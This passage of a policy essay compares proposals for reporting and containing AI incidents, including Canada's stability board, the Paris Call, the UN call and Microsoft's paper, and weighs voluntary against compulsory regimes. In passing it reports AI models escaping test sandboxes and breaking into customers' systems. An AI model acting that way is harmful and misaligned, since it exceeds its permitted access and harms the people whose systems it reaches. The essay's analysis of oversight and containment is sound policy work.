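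### Canada, Paris and the United Nations

The government proposal that most resembles the letter's is an earlier one from Canada. By the end of September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had floated an international "technology stability board". According to BetaKit, the board would regulate how companies test, evaluate and release models, and would include ways to report incidents. That is more power than the scientists asked for, since their letter gives the proposed body no say over releases. Solomon's board is still an idea, and it is unclear who would join, whether companies would have to report incidents, or what the public would see.

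The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created in 2009 after the financial crisis. Mark Carney, who became Canada's prime minister in 2025, chaired it for seven years. The board's members include the United States and China. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but member governments promise to carry them out and let other members review their progress.

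If Solomon means to copy that arrangement, he could start without a treaty, which would save years. But finance ministries and central banks already had legal power over banks when they joined the Financial Stability Board, and few governments have comparable power over AI developers. An AI board could agree on a sensible containment standard that most of its members had no legal power to apply.

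Canada also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with France and four other countries. Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

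The shared alerts are the closest that any group of governments and companies has come to the letter's reports. They could have been useful in July, when Irregular's open connection had affected several developers at once. But the alerts have no deadline, so a company could wait seven weeks to send one and still keep its promise. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Half of the developers in this year's break-ins are therefore outside the arrangement, as is the government with the most authority over all of them.

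On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the UN, so this route would at least include them from the start. But Guterres cannot compel member states to act, and they would have to negotiate the text. A framework for all AI risks gives them far more to disagree about than a form for reporting sandbox breaches. A year looks optimistic for the whole framework, but it might be enough to agree on a common definition of an incident and a list of national contact points.

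### What companies propose

Microsoft, which signed the Paris Call but not the Accord, wants more than voluntary commitments. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for governments to set safety and robustness standards.

Parts of the paper could serve as an outline for a containment standard. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits and keep records that others could verify. Systems that could do a lot of damage would have an externally controlled "safety brake" that could pause, isolate or terminate them. These measures cover agents in ordinary use, where the scientists' air gap is hardest to apply.

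Microsoft divides information sharing after something goes wrong into three kinds. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents. They would also work with governments to contain and repair the damage, and near misses, vulnerabilities and warning signals would go through a protected channel. This division is sensible, but much depends on the definition of "critical". If the definition requires serious harm, as most laws in force do, it would exclude most of this year's break-ins.

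Microsoft proposes a network of national contact points rather than a new international body. Countries would record incidents using compatible categories and common fields, and share information through secure channels that build on existing cooperation. This network could start sooner than a new organisation, but nobody in it would be responsible for noticing that one contractor's mistake had caused incidents in several countries. The executive summary of Microsoft's paper also contains no commitment to make incident reports public.

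Microsoft may find it easier than its competitors to ask for strict reporting, since none of the year's main cases involved a Microsoft model. Still, a large AI company's call for compulsory reporting weakens the claim that the industry could not cope with it.

OpenAI has been moving in a similar direction within the United States. Before the summer's incidents, it had already published a blueprint for a federal framework. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) listed the blueprint's most important requirements as tests for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate", which would tie government purchases to compliance. It criticized the blueprint for presenting as a list of obligations what was "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". An auditor, for example, needs a standard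 to audit against.

The scientists' letter has the same problem, because the compulsory reports it proposes depend on definitions, a recipient and a law that do not yet exist. In August, OpenAI asked California to widen its reporting law, so the company accepts that a government can compel reports, but it does not seem to have endorsed an international registry.

| Step | Status in early December | Common standards | Compulsory reports | Publication |
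|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Six companies will write best practices together | No; reports go to each company's own board | No |
| US federal bills | Proposals | A duty of care and safety reviews in some bills | On dangerous capabilities, in one House bill | No registry of failures reported |
| Solomon's board | An idea | Yes, for testing, evaluation and release | Reporting planned, but it is unclear whether companies would have to take part | Unclear |
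| Paris Call | Signed, voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate", no common risk limits | No; signatories promise to share alerts | No public registry reported |
| UN Secretary-General's call | A request to governments | A global framework, not yet written | For governments to negotiate | For governments to negotiate |
| Microsoft's paper | A proposal | Set by governments and compatible across borders | Yes, for defined critical incidents | Not in the executive summary |

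### Is a voluntary regime faster?

The speed at which companies can act supports Trump's preference for self-policing. On the same day in September that six competitors signed an agreement, one senator stopped a bill. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard whenever models change, while a law may take years to have any effect. Congress passed its main law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that law still imposes no duty on anyone.

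Companies can sign the Accord quickly, but its published commitments do not appear to include a date by which a company must appoint its auditor or set up its committee. Companies acting voluntarily have also not been consistently fast at informing people. OpenAI took one day, while Google took seven weeks. ARI's coalition criticizes voluntary commitments more generally, saying they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

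Companies that are raising money have a reason not to disclose incidents. In the week of the Accord, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, as Basu notes. Anthropic did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus. But a warning about the whole technology probably harms a company less than an account of how its own model broke into a customer's systems, especially if competitors have kept similar incidents quiet.

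The disagreement is over whether the companies with the most embarrassing incidents will report them voluntarily. Google's conduct suggests that they sometimes won't. The argument that voluntary measures are faster is much stronger for standards, because the details change quickly and the developers know them best. Governments could therefore accept voluntary standards for now and still pass a short law that requires incident reports and leaves the technical details to guidance. That would be a smaller task than passing the bills now in Congress, most of which would determine who can stop a release.

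### Trade secrets and attackers

A report on how a model escaped may describe the developer's internal systems, reveal an unreleased product, or show attackers a method that still works. No prominent critic seems to have raised this objection to the letter specifically, but government and company practices reflect it. The US administration keeps its review framework private, and Microsoft would protect reports of near misses and vulnerabilities.

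Aviation and software security have long kept private reports separate from public accounts and delayed publishing dangerous details. This year's disclosures suggest that AI developers can do the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI presumably left out whatever they thought too sensitive, and what they published was still useful to other developers.

Governments' version of this objection is harder to answer. The White House asked developers in September to keep new models from AISI, so it is unlikely to want an international registry to receive a description of what an unreleased American model can do. One compromise would give a national authority a fixed number of days to review each report and remove details that threaten security before the registry receives it. This would delay reports somewhat, and officials might also remove details that are merely embarrassing. The registry should at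 least be able to disclose that a report exists and that a government has withheld part of it.

### Would China join?

The usual form of this objection is that rules followed only by Western companies would slow them down while Chinese developers catch up. Containment does take time. By AISI's figures, closed models lead the best Chinese open-weight models in hacking by four to seven months. If a pause like AISI's delayed a whole company by two months, it would use up roughly 30% to 50% of that lead.

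The real cost would be lower, because a developer that pauses its hacking tests can continue most of its other work. The developer also gets part of the benefit of containment, because it avoids investigations, angry customers and the months of searching through records that followed this summer's incidents. This gives each developer some reason to build stronger sandboxes even if no other developer does.

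A different worry about a public registry is that Chinese companies could read about American mistakes without reporting their own. But Americans should want Chinese laboratories to know about these mistakes, because an agent that escapes from a test in Hangzhou can attack a server in Ohio. Rival countries already share reports about nuclear plants for a similar reason.

Some Chinese scientists support the general idea. One of the letter's signatories works at Tsinghua University, and Chinese researchers joined the 2024 call in Venice for incident reporting. Their support does not commit the Chinese government or Chinese companies to anything.

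For now, American membership matters more than Chinese membership. American developers made the models in all seven of this year's main cases, so a body that included the United States but not China could have covered them all. If China had joined instead, no member government could have compelled those developers to report. The United States stayed out of the Paris Call, and CAISSI's duties include resisting foreign regulation. Whether the American government would take part is therefore a more pressing question than China's likely absence, which some people cite as a reason not to start.

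### Models that anyone can download

Critics could fairly ask why closed developers should accept strict rules if anyone can download a comparable model six months later and run it outside any laboratory's containment. The letter does not answer this objection, which is a weakness.

Parts of the proposal would still work, since the recommendations cover a developer's tests before release and any organisation that runs a copy afterwards. Microsoft would also require companies that supply computing power to identify customers who obtain it on the scale that the most advanced models need, and to watch for signs of serious misuse. That might catch a group renting thousands of chips, but it would not catch someone running a smaller model at home.

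Defenders would have to repair their systems before such users could exploit them. Microsoft wants governments and industry to use the period between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers could target. To do that, they need to know what the strongest models have already done. By AISI's estimate of the gap, a hacking ability that a closed model showed in July 2026 would become available to anyone with the right hardware between about November and February. Defenders who received a report in August would have at least three months to prepare, while a report published a year later would leave them no time.
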